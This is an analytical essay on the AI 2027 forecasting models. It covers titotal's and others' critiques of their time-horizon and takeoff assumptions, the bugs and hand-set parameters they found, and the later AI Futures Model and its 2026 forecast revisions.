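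The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, was the one Lifland preferred. It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of small AI research tasks, and estimates when AI will match the best people on it. The forecasters then list what such an AI would still lack and estimate how long each gap takes to close. They asked FutureSearch, a company of professional forecasters, to do the same. These are the median estimates, in months at the 2024 pace:

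| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of up to about a month, in small codebases | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A company's own specialized projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
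| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The first row comes from another time horizon calculation. The rest are mostly direct guesses, and FutureSearch's add up to more than twice Lifland's. *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, objects that such forecasts have a bad record because people discover more gaps once AI closes the known ones. The reply on the same page argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the final goal, but concedes that people once thought chess would require general intelligence.

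The first method gave both forecasters a median of 2027. The second gave Jurkovic a median of 2027 again, Lifland 2028 and FutureSearch 2032. After adjusting by judgment for influences such as geopolitics, Lifland arrived at a median of 2030 and Jurkovic at 2028. The story's date, March 2027, was close to the forecasters' most likely year but earlier than their medians.

### The separate takeoff forecast

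AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts where the timelines forecast ends. For each milestone after the superhuman coder, the forecasters estimated how long people would need to reach the next one without AI help or additional computing power. They also estimated how many times faster research would go with AI at that level.

| Milestone | Median date | Date in the story | Years to the next milestone, people only (80% range) | Speedup |
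|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that matches the best researchers | July 2027 | August 2027 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| AI vastly better than the best researchers | November 2027 | November 2027 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
| AI much better than the best person at every mental task | April 2028 | December 2027 | | 2,000 |

Dividing the years of human research by the speedup gives approximately the published dates. In the timelines model, the speedup rises exponentially from 25 to 250, which reduces 19 years of human research to 3.6 months, about the time from July to November. The same calculation reduces 95 years to just under two months.

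The arithmetic also shows that the forecast barely constrains the last step. AI finishes it in a day and a half if people would need 2.4 years, and in almost 1,700 years if they would need a million. When critics said the forecasters had assumed a software intelligence explosion, Lifland pointed out that 10% of the simulations don't reach superintelligence before 2100. But the explosion fails in those runs only because the remaining research is enormous. The speedups are inputs, and no experiment has measured a speedup of 250. Kokotajlo said that the takeoff forecast for the first draft of the story was a simplified version of Davidson's model, and that the group mostly used its successor as a sanity check.

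### A horizon that becomes infinite

The physicist, who writes under a pseudonym, published his critique on his blog. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, begins with the superexponential pattern, for which the forecasters gave a description but no equation. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

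The total time for any number of doublings stays below 45 months, which is ten times the length of the first doubling. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in spring 2025 and therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, he got a negative number with an imaginary part.

The starting horizon therefore has little influence. The following table gives the months needed to reach each forecaster's threshold, before any speedup from AI, when the initial horizon is 15 minutes and when it is 15 nanoseconds:

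| Threshold | Pattern | From 15 minutes | From 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Superexponential | 29 | 45 |
| | Exponential | 45 | 206 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | Superexponential | 37 | 45 |
| | Exponential | 73 | 234 |

Making the AI's starting time horizon 60 billion times shorter delays a superhuman coder by 8 to 15 months under the superexponential pattern and by more than 13 years under the exponential one. A realistic change, from 15 minutes to 30, removes only the last and shortest doubling under the superexponential pattern, so the AI reaches Jurkovic's threshold less than two months sooner.

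The limit remains in the model's code, although it varies between runs. According to titotal, every run of the April version used the same 15-minute starting horizon and the same 10% cut in each successive doubling time. The first doubling time had an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, so the limit ranged from about 25 to 90 months. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median, however, moved to 2035, because more than half of the runs don't use the superexponential pattern. The test therefore exposes a defect in that pattern but doesn't show that the whole forecast was insensitive to its starting point.

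Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of the superexponential pattern, because the case for it is weaker at short horizons. His position is consistent, but the result still depends on a probability he chose by judgment.

He also said, correctly, that the growth pattern matters much less in his preferred method. In that method, the horizon has to grow only from about 2.7 hours to about 90, which takes five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, all five take 15 months under exponential growth and 12 under superexponential growth.

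The fixed 10% seems a more serious omission than the fixed 15 minutes. Lifland's threshold is 51 months away if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, 37 months away at 10%, and 22 months away at 20%. But when Lifland added uncertainty about this rate in an update, the median moved by only one month, since faster and slower rates largely offset each other. The rate affects the range of possible dates more than it affects the median.

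### The case for ever-shorter doublings

One of the forecasters' four reasons for the superexponential pattern was that AI companies now release models sooner after finishing them. OpenAI reportedly held GPT-4 back for seven months, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one. titotal noticed that this implies slower progress, because the two models would have been finished about six months further apart than their release dates suggest. Lifland agreed, and the forecasters later marked the argument as mistaken.

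They also pointed to the faster doubling since 2024. But a single acceleration is weak evidence that every doubling will be faster than the last, and METR had warned that it might be a one-time gain from a new way of training. The third reason, which Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned but did not rely on, was that superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats people, so a superhuman AI's horizon would still be finite if its success rate kept falling as tasks got longer.

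The remaining argument, which Lifland still defended afterwards, is that each doubling of task length is easier than the last. Someone who can do a one-month project can probably do a two-month one, whereas learning to do two-day tasks may require skills that one-day tasks don't. Under the 10% rule, going from one month to two takes a little over 60% as long as going from one day to two. titotal doubted the argument even for people, because he thought an amateur following tutorials could manage a week-long job, while a year-long job needs years of experience. AI learns from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

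In a later comment he calculated that, with the median settings, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Nobody can greatly increase computing power, data or staff in that time, and AI's own contribution doesn't count here because the model adds it separately. It is therefore unclear what would cause the improvement. The example is extreme, since Lifland's median threshold is ten years, but the same problem arises there, where a doubling takes a little over three weeks. An intuition about which projects people find easy doesn't explain the improvement in either case.

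Peter Johnson, an earlier critic whose suggestions led to Lifland's update, argued that the speedup since 2024 could already reflect AI helping researchers. If so, citing the speedup as evidence for shorter doublings and then adding AI's help separately counts that help twice. Johnson also thought that the two accelerating terms almost determined the result, and that a forecaster with no stake in the date would have said so prominently.

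### Running the model backward

titotal also ran the simulation into the past, which the forecasters hadn't done. It implied that total AI progress in 2022 ran at about 0.6 times the 2024 pace. Jurkovic, however, had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster in 2022–2024 than it would have been without them. titotal concluded that the speedup equation was wrong.

He was right, and the cause was a bug. In a December 2025 note, the forecasters explained that they had meant only the extra speed from AI to grow exponentially. If AI currently makes algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast and a superhuman coder makes it 8.5 times as fast, the extra speed grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway there, research should be 1.87 times as fast as normal (1 + 0.1 × √75). The code instead made the whole multiplier grow exponentially from 1.1 to 8.5, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point.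 Extended into the past, the intended formula approaches the normal human pace, while the coded one approaches zero, as though people made no progress without AI.

The bug made the model's forecast for superhuman coders too early. With exponential growth and Lifland's median values, reaching a superhuman coder would take 77 months at the 2024 pace of progress. AI's help shortens this to about 40 months with the bug and about 50 without it. The forecasters estimated that the bug had moved their median by about nine months.

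The horizon curves also fit past data badly. Once titotal added the speedups, the median superexponential curve didn't match METR's data, and the "exponential" curve, which the speedups also make superexponential, was only somewhat closer. But a better fit would not have settled much, because titotal found two faster-than-exponential curves that fit METR's 11 data points equally well. One becomes infinite before 2030, and the other reaches a horizon of a few months by then.

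He went on to draw six curves, each with a story about why progress might follow it. Some of the stories dismiss the early data, while others use all of it. He then read off when each curve crosses the two thresholds:

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Lifland and Jurkovic's superexponential curve, with speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
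| Exponential at the pace since 2024 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating curve fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The table makes a good case that the choice of curve matters more than any parameter within it, and the forecasters' probabilities covered only part of this range. Their subexponential pattern allows progress to slow, but the horizon still grows without limit.

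### Numbers set by hand and a graph from elsewhere

The benchmark in the benchmarks-and-gaps method is RE-Bench, where the best AI scored about 0.6 in early 2025. The forecasters took 1.5 as the level of the best people, assumed that scores would follow an S-shaped curve up to about 2, and projected that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026. titotal objected that nobody can predict where such a curve will level off until it has clearly begun to. When he estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve was already near its top.

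Lifland's answer here is better. METR's reference solutions score 1.0, so a curve that levels off near 0.5 can't be right, and it makes sense to set the ceiling from knowledge of the tasks. titotal's narrower point still holds. The forecasters had written that changing the ceiling by 0.25 made little difference, but with a ceiling below 1.5, AI would never reach that score. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy of the forecast on the Alignment Forum, has the original sentence, to which the current version adds "within this range".

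The simulation does not use the projection. Its code takes the date from ranges that each forecaster set by hand, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word when he found the ranges in one of its tables. The forecasters had also said that they departed from the projection because no AI had set a new record in early 2025. Still, a reader could easily have believed that the benchmark data determined the date.

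The hand-set numbers also conflict with the trend. In Lifland's median case, AI reaches the RE-Bench level after about 1.8 years, with a horizon of 2.7 hours. At one doubling every 4.5 months, the horizon would be about seven hours by then. Part of the difference arises because the second method measures horizons against top experts, who work faster than METR's participants. The forecasters explained this only in December 2025. They also corrected Lifland's estimate of about seven months for the speed and cost gap. Sounder reasoning would have given 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data used.

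The most widely seen problem was a graph on the website, a smooth curve that ran through METR's data to a superhuman coder in 2027. No version of the model had produced this curve. The graph showed the last AI model's horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest AI models. The caption of a later version described each doubling as 15% easier, but the timelines model used 10%, and that difference alone moves the point where the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 30. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story's prose, and Kokotajlo had posted new AI results on versions of the curve as weak evidence for the forecast. Lifland told titotal that he meant the curve to give "a rough sense" of the model. He then plotted simulation runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the curve didn't represent them.

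### What Lifland conceded and what he kept

Lifland replied in a comment for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for the mistakes he found. Besides their concessions on the graph and the argument about release dates, they agreed that they should have said more clearly that the "exponential" case accelerates and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgment. They also accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the second method.

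By then Lifland had already updated his model, mainly in response to Johnson. The median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 for the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 for the second. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research borrowed from Davidson's model, delayed the first method's median by 13 months and the second's by 8. He also replaced the fixed chance of superexponential growth with one that rises as horizons lengthen. titotal thought this was worse, because recent data could no longer support a pattern that might not begin until years later.

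Lifland kept the main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. His updated models still put the probability at roughly 25% to 40%. He said that without any built-in superexponential growth, it would be much lower but still above 10%. He admitted that his choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary", though he found titotal's alternative less plausible. He first commented that the critique wouldn't move his median much, then edited the comment to say that it might.

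He justified publishing the model by arguing that forecasting advanced AI is important and that nobody can account for all the relevant factors without estimating some by intuition. Publishing a model lets others see where the estimates come from and attack them, and it gives later forecasters something to improve. He considered his timelines model the least bad in existence and challenged critics to build a better one.

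The episode supports the part about transparency, because titotal and Johnson could run the code and find out what it did. It doesn't support the idea that publication alone makes a model clear. One LessWrong commenter said that a forecast drawn from clear trends and a forecast shaped to match the intuitions of well-informed people are different kinds of evidence, and that the presentation had implied the forecast was drawn from clear trends. The commenter also rejected "least bad" as a defense, on the grounds that a model's rigor shouldn't be judged relative to other models.

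Lifland agreed that he could have warned readers that the forecast depended on parameters set by intuition. He had hesitated because he thought a warning might convince people outside his community that the model was useless, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. The group added the warning in December 2025, when it also released a replacement model that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

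### How much the story depended on the model

Habryka thought critics should focus on the scenario instead of the timelines supplement. He compared the supplement to a rough calculation in the middle of a blog post, which checks that an idea isn't absurd but isn't the reason for believing it. Kokotajlo gave the timelines model somewhat more credit, saying the group would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. The group wrote the story and the supplements in parallel, and he had set the story's date from his own median at the time. Later modeling and new evidence moved his median to 2028 before publication, but he kept the date because changing it would have taken a lot of work without affecting the lessons.

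Lifland estimated that the timelines model received about 5% as much effort as the story. Hundreds of people commented on drafts of the story, but almost none seem to have read the timelines write-up, and nobody raised titotal's objections.

A sanity check is informative only if it can fail, and Kokotajlo's change of view shows that this one could shift its makers' forecasts by a year. But the forecasters used a free curve, hand-set dates and wide ranges, so a result that excluded 2027 would have been hard to get. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had made a similar complaint about biological anchors, thought the forecast would persuade only people who already accepted the premises of a near-term intelligence explosion.

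### Can a poor model be worse than none?

titotal's conclusion went beyond this model. He had no objection to "shoddy toy models" as an exercise, but he objected to people making life decisions based on them, which he had seen happen with *AI 2027*. In physics, he wrote, a model needs a strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it. He recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI.

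A writer who works on AI governance accepted the technical criticism but rejected the advice, arguing that doing nothing is also a bet, which most people make without a model. In the writer's view, saving less for a few years or postponing a family is a reasonable hedge, though it has drawbacks if AI develops slowly. In AI policy, there may be no plan that works in every case. Someone who expects advanced AI in a few years should seek influence now, while someone who expects it in thirty should build expertise, and mixing the two may achieve little in either case. Even rough evidence about the date is therefore valuable, and a rigorous forecast could come too late to use.

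Suppose the short-term plan is worth 10 if AI arrives soon and nothing otherwise, and the long-term plan is worth 4 if AI arrives late and nothing otherwise. The short-term plan is better if the probability of early arrival is above 29%. Lifland's updated figure of 25% to 40% mostly favors the short-term plan. Without superexponential growth, he thought the figure would be near 10%, which favors the long-term plan. A rough model can be useful to this person, but the choice depends on superexponential growth, the assumption titotal attacked.

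Other people asked titotal which better model they should use, since every decision relies on some picture of the future. Gregory Lewis answered that anyone who wants to use models under severe uncertainty should collect many of them, including ones in which progress slows or stops, and give the AI 2027 model very little weight. He took titotal to be arguing that the forecasters' work gave people who doubted the 2027 date no reason to change their minds, and that its publicity wrongly suggested it did, rather than that 2027 was slightly less likely than the forecasters thought.

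Another commenter gave historical examples of formal models that did harm. The economist Paul Samuelson wrongly predicted that Soviet output would overtake America's, and the commenter thought these predictions were worse than having no model at all. "Growth in a Time of Debt", an influential economics paper, helped politicians justify austerity in Europe in the 2010s, until other researchers found that a spreadsheet error had left several countries out of an average. In both cases, the numbers made a conclusion seem better supported than it was. This is a good argument against assuming that a formal model is automatically better than informed judgment. The person the commenter was answering had used "model" to mean any basis for a decision, including intuition, and agreed that intuition might sometimes do better than a formal model.

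The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defended the forecasters on different grounds. He thought titotal had demanded too close a fit to past data, since the curve that best describes 2019 to 2025 isn't necessarily the best guide to 2027. A forecaster who believes that AI development changed around 2024 has a reason to give older models less weight. The earliest horizons were only seconds long, so a small absolute error in them looks large on METR's logarithmic graph. Mowshowitz also disliked the word "bad" in titotal's title, which he saw as an attempt to lower the status of *AI 2027*. A commenter replied that *AI 2027*, a dramatic story with a publicity campaign, had itself been a bid for status.

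Mowshowitz's point applies to the six curves, since a poor match with GPT-2's result is weak evidence about the next two years. But it doesn't justify omitting a backcast. When titotal ran the model a few years into the past, its output contradicted one of the forecasters' own estimates because of a coding error that shifted the results by about nine months.

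## The AI Futures Model and its revised forecasts

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the timelines and takeoff models behind *AI 2027* with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner put it on a website where visitors can change the inputs. The group revised its forecasts in April and August 2026, and also graded *AI 2027*'s predictions against what had happened. Because it listed its reasons for each revision, outsiders can ask how much of a change in a forecast date came from new evidence rather than new opinions.

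### From an automated coder to superintelligence

The model follows a leading AI company through three stages. The first ends when the company has an automated coder, an AI that can replace its whole coding staff. If the company spent 5% of its present computing power on running this AI, it could progress as fast without human coders as it would with them and no AI. This standard is less demanding than the 2025 model's superhuman coder, which also had to be far faster and more numerous than the company's engineers.

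The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third stage people no longer contribute, and AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. Along the way it becomes superintelligent, which means that at nearly every mental task it is twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional. Some simulated takeoffs last months, but in others AI's self-improvement stalls and the company needs more chips to make further progress.

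Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, couldn't find the equations in one place, so he talked to the team and wrote them out in a comment under the LessWrong copy of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Software efficiency, S, follows nearly the same equation as in the toy model:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

T is the company's research taste and X is its experiment throughput, which depends on coding labor and on computing power for experiments. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. Tasks substitute poorly for one another (ρ = −2), so the ones AI can't do limit total output. By the formula from Davidson's model, unlimited AI labor on half of the tasks has at most the same effect as multiplying the number of coders by 2.8. Coders also get in one another's way, so the model takes roughly the square root of that multiplier,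 which reduces the gain to a factor of 1.7. Coding labor and experiment compute are slight complements, with an elasticity σ of about 0.87, so extra coders eventually stop helping when chips are scarce.

In the model, research taste has no such ceiling until AI approaches the limits of intelligence. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would therefore get about 50 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Kwa had no idea whether that was right, and nobody can check it against people because no one is that far above the median.

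After full automation, the outcome depends mainly on how many times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles (m) and on the rate at which ideas get harder to find (β). If m is larger than β, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed shorter than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips. The modelers call this a taste-only singularity. Lifland's median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. Their ratio, 0.79, corresponds to r in the toy model. With these values, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1), or 1.2, times as long as the one before, so taste alone doesn't produce an explosion in the median case, though it does in 38% of the simulations.

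### Data and guesses

The announcement says that only some of the inputs come from data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The most influential ones have very different origins:

| Input | Origin |
|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon (5.5 months in December 2025) | METR's measurements, weighed by judgment |
| How much easier each doubling gets | Mostly a theoretical argument that a superhuman AI's horizon must be infinite |
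| Horizon an automated coder needs | Judgment: three years for Kokotajlo, about 125 for Lifland |
| Gain from unlimited coding labor | Estimates about hypothetical companies, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 times |
| Speed at which AI's research taste improves | Analogy with how fast AI passed through the human range on other measures |

The modelers then adjusted the output by hand. Lifland moved the median date for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, because the model might contain mistakes and leaves out data shortages. He had made a similar adjustment to the 2025 model and thought events had proved him right. He adjusted takeoff in the other direction, raising the chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the simulation leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

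Kokotajlo wrote that the model clashed with his intuition that an automated coder was less than five years away, and that he had mostly deferred to the model. The two published copies of the post differ on how far he deferred. In one he keeps the model's median and widens the range, and in the other he adds a year. A forecast attributed to the AI Futures Model may therefore be the simulation's output, Lifland's view or either version of Kokotajlo's.

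### Five years of corrections

With Lifland's median inputs, the time horizon method of April 2025 had given a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings get shorter, or September 2028 if they don't. The new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the larger of these gaps as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
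| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labor | About 1 year |
| Other parameter estimates | About 1 year |

Slower-than-expected growth in METR's 80% time horizons accounts for only 0.6 of the five years. The group says that better modeling changed its views more than new evidence did.

Part of the two-year item on automation comes from an error that the modelers hadn't noticed. In the old equations, software progress never got harder (β = 0), so AI that doubled research speed would have doubled the growth rate forever. The rest comes from lower estimates of AI's help in the intermediate years, and the modelers attribute about half of that reduction to the interpolation bug that titotal's critique exposed. These corrections answer several of the 2025 objections. They also support the broader complaint about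 hidden structure, since part of the largest correction removed an assumption that nobody had written down.

The modelers kept the growth pattern in which each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model forecasts an automated coder in 2029, or in 2034 if doublings stay equally hard. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. One critic of the 2025 model, asked about its replacement, wanted to see it tested against data first. He noted that the faster curve had failed to hold up over most of a year in which METR's plain exponential did.

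A commenter on the LessWrong copy made a more basic objection. The model uses the horizon only to find how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The argument that horizons must become infinite is about the measuring scale and has no bearing on how much effective compute an AI needs to replace a company's coders. Suppose someone expects an automated coder at a certain level of effective compute, then learns that METR's horizon will rise faster with effective compute than they thought. They have learned little about coders, but the model now gives an earlier date. Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace coders. This seems right if the required horizon is known independently. But the modelers choose it by judgment, so someone who switches to the faster curve could reasonably raise the requirement as well. Kokotajlo admitted that his own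 requirement was "kinda up in the air" when he changed the curve.

Others questioned how the model treats research taste. One commenter said that researchers learn taste by running experiments and that it goes stale as the field moves on. If so, taste depends on how many experiments a company can run, but in the model it rises automatically with effective compute. The modelers have no data to settle this, and their evidence on how much taste varies among human researchers includes a survey with 12 responses.

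### What moved the dates in April

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four reasons. They switched to a new version of METR's task set and added newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6. They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

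They didn't say how much each change contributed, but Lifland's forecast is a partial control. The update lists no change in his required horizon, yet his median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's. The comparison is inexact because his required horizon is much longer and takes more doublings to reach, so a faster doubling time affects his forecast more.

A rough calculation separates the two effects for Kokotajlo. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. Ignoring AI's help with research and any slowdown in computing power, the months needed to reach the requirement are:

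| | Doublings stay equally long | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5-month doubling, three years required | 69 | 40 |
| Only the requirement cut to one year | 60 | 38 |
| Only the doubling time cut to 4 months | 50 | 29 |
| Both changes | 44 | 27 |

The lower requirement accounts for 15% to 35% of the total change, depending on the growth pattern and the order of the steps. The doubling time accounts for the rest, and it mattered more in the full model. In December Kokotajlo had reported that if every doubling is equally hard, replacing his usual doubling time with one of about four months moves the arrival of the automated coder from 2034 to 2030. So measurements probably moved his median more than his change of mind about the requirement did.

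But the measurements themselves depended on judgment. Part of the faster trend came from METR changing its task set, and part from the modelers reanalyzing old data points. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo had expected the trend to slow. AI companies had sharply increased their use of reinforcement learning from a low base, and he thought they couldn't keep doing so once it took up most of their training compute. A commenter had similarly argued that the acceleration since 2024 was a temporary effect of new and expensive methods. When the next models continued the fast trend, Kokotajlo adopted it as the current pace. Opus 4.6 also affected his forecast twice, through its measured horizon and through his impression of it, which is justified only if the model was more useful in practice than its horizon suggested.

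The two forecasters' estimates still differed by about two years after the revision. In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, one of the modelers attributed the gap to different parameters and to "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon progress in coding agents leads to an automated coder.

### Measuring horizons beyond 16 hours

The April forecasts depend on a measurement that METR may not be able to continue. Longer tasks cost more to build, and METR has to pay skilled people to complete them. Kokotajlo worried in December that METR would have more or less given up by 2027. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

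If the true figure were 64 hours rather than the lower bound of 16, the AI would be two doublings further along the trend, or eight months at the recent pace. The lack of long tasks also makes it harder to learn whether doublings are getting easier, which is the model's most influential assumption. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon after one year is 8 times as long if every doubling takes the same time, and 10.4 times as long if each takes 10% less time than the one before. That 30% difference is hard to detect, given that METR lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% in March 2026 by correcting how it fitted its curves. After two years the horizon is 64 times as long in one case and about 400 times in the other. That difference would be obvious, but by then even the slower curve, starting from 16 hours, has reached half a working year.

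The existing figures also have flaws. According to Kokotajlo, the people who set the times for the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who did the shorter ones. The curve-fitting can also lower an AI's horizon when the AI gets better at some tasks. He thought neither problem made a large difference. Kwa questioned the concept of a horizon itself, asking whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with as much feedback from a manager as a person gets, or with less. METR has no tasks that long, so this question can't be answered from its data.

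### Eight parameters instead of 33

In February 2026 Kwa published a deliberately simpler rival model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use a time horizon. Kwa built it in about 15 hours and made three choices that slow progress. AI automates an ever larger share of research work but never all of it, automated tasks can't make up for the others at all, and the growth of AI capability never speeds up by itself, as it does when each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

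In this model, f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, L is human labor and C is computing power:

dS/dt = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

The factor 1/(1−f) appears because people move to the remaining tasks, as in Davidson's model. The share f follows an S-curve in effective compute (C times S). Kwa guessed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026, and that going from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute.

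These guesses are enough to reproduce the result approximately by hand. Software efficiency initially grows 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. On an S-curve of this kind, the odds of automation (the automated share divided by the rest) multiply by 2.7 with each 17-fold increase in effective compute, if we take the middle of Kwa's range, so they grow about 2.5-fold a year. For AI to do 99% of the work, the odds have to rise from 0.6 to 99, which takes 5.7 years, until late 2031. The full simulation, which adds AI's help with research and a slowdown in chip supply, gives a median in 2032. The same arithmetic gives early 2029 at the fast end of Kwa's range and 2034 at the slow end.

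AI's contribution to research hardly matters in this calculation. At the middle of Kwa's ranges α is about 0.2, so raising automation from 37.5% to 99% makes research only about 2.4 times as fast. The growth of computing power, which Kwa set outside the model, has a much larger effect. This explains why labor's share barely affected the date in his sensitivity analysis, while the steepness of the S-curve and β mattered most. The model's simplicity makes it easy to see that the forecast is mostly an extrapolation of two trends plus a guess about how capability turns into automation.

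Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people slow it down. By a wall he meant that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, no better AI designs appear, and companies run out of new ways to spend resources. Many skeptics expect roughly that, so his conclusion leaves much of the disagreement unsettled. One of the AI Futures modelers thought the simple model was implausibly confident about reaching 99% before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own overall view was less certain than its output. The two models give similar dates, but this is weak confirmation because Kwa took much of the structure, and the later growth of computing power, from the AI Futures Model. He didn't test his model on earlier years, which he thought was probably not feasible because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

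### Uplift and revenue in August

By August the group had accepted much of Kwa's criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the time horizon method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to set the requirement and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

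A three-parameter version shows how this works. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one guess at a time, and counting from August 2026, gives:

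| Guess | Months | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | Mid-2028 |
| Current uplift 1.04, his rough lower bound | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Current uplift 4, as in Anthropic's staff survey | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| Required uplift 32 | 25 | Autumn 2028 |

The choice of endpoint affects the forecast much less than it did with time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. By contrast, going from Kokotajlo's one-year horizon to the 125 years Lifland had started with takes seven doublings, or 28 months at a constant four months each.

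Uncertainty has instead moved to the present, which researchers can at least study, though their results so far disagree. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expect AI to help were less willing to take part. In Anthropic's survey, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every two months. The modelers lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-run trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5, partly in deference to colleagues. The modelers point out that the doubling time isn't affected if staff exaggerate the extra speed by a constant factor. But it is very sensitive to the starting value when the extra speed starts near zero. If uplift had started at 1.1 instead of 1.25 and still reached 4, the doubling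 time would be 1.4 months, and if AI had slowed engineers down at first, as METR's 2025 trial found, the doubling time would be undefined.

The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The modelers then guess what revenue such a company would have when it first gets an automated coder. They expect growth to slow, so they assume revenue will grow 5- to 7-fold a year instead of Anthropic's recent tenfold.

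Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizon gave him almost the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. He had taken the sensible precaution of setting the inputs without calculating the results. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, which also use the same equations for research and the same projections of computing power. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simplified model's results before choosing his uplift values. Halstead trusted the output less and lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

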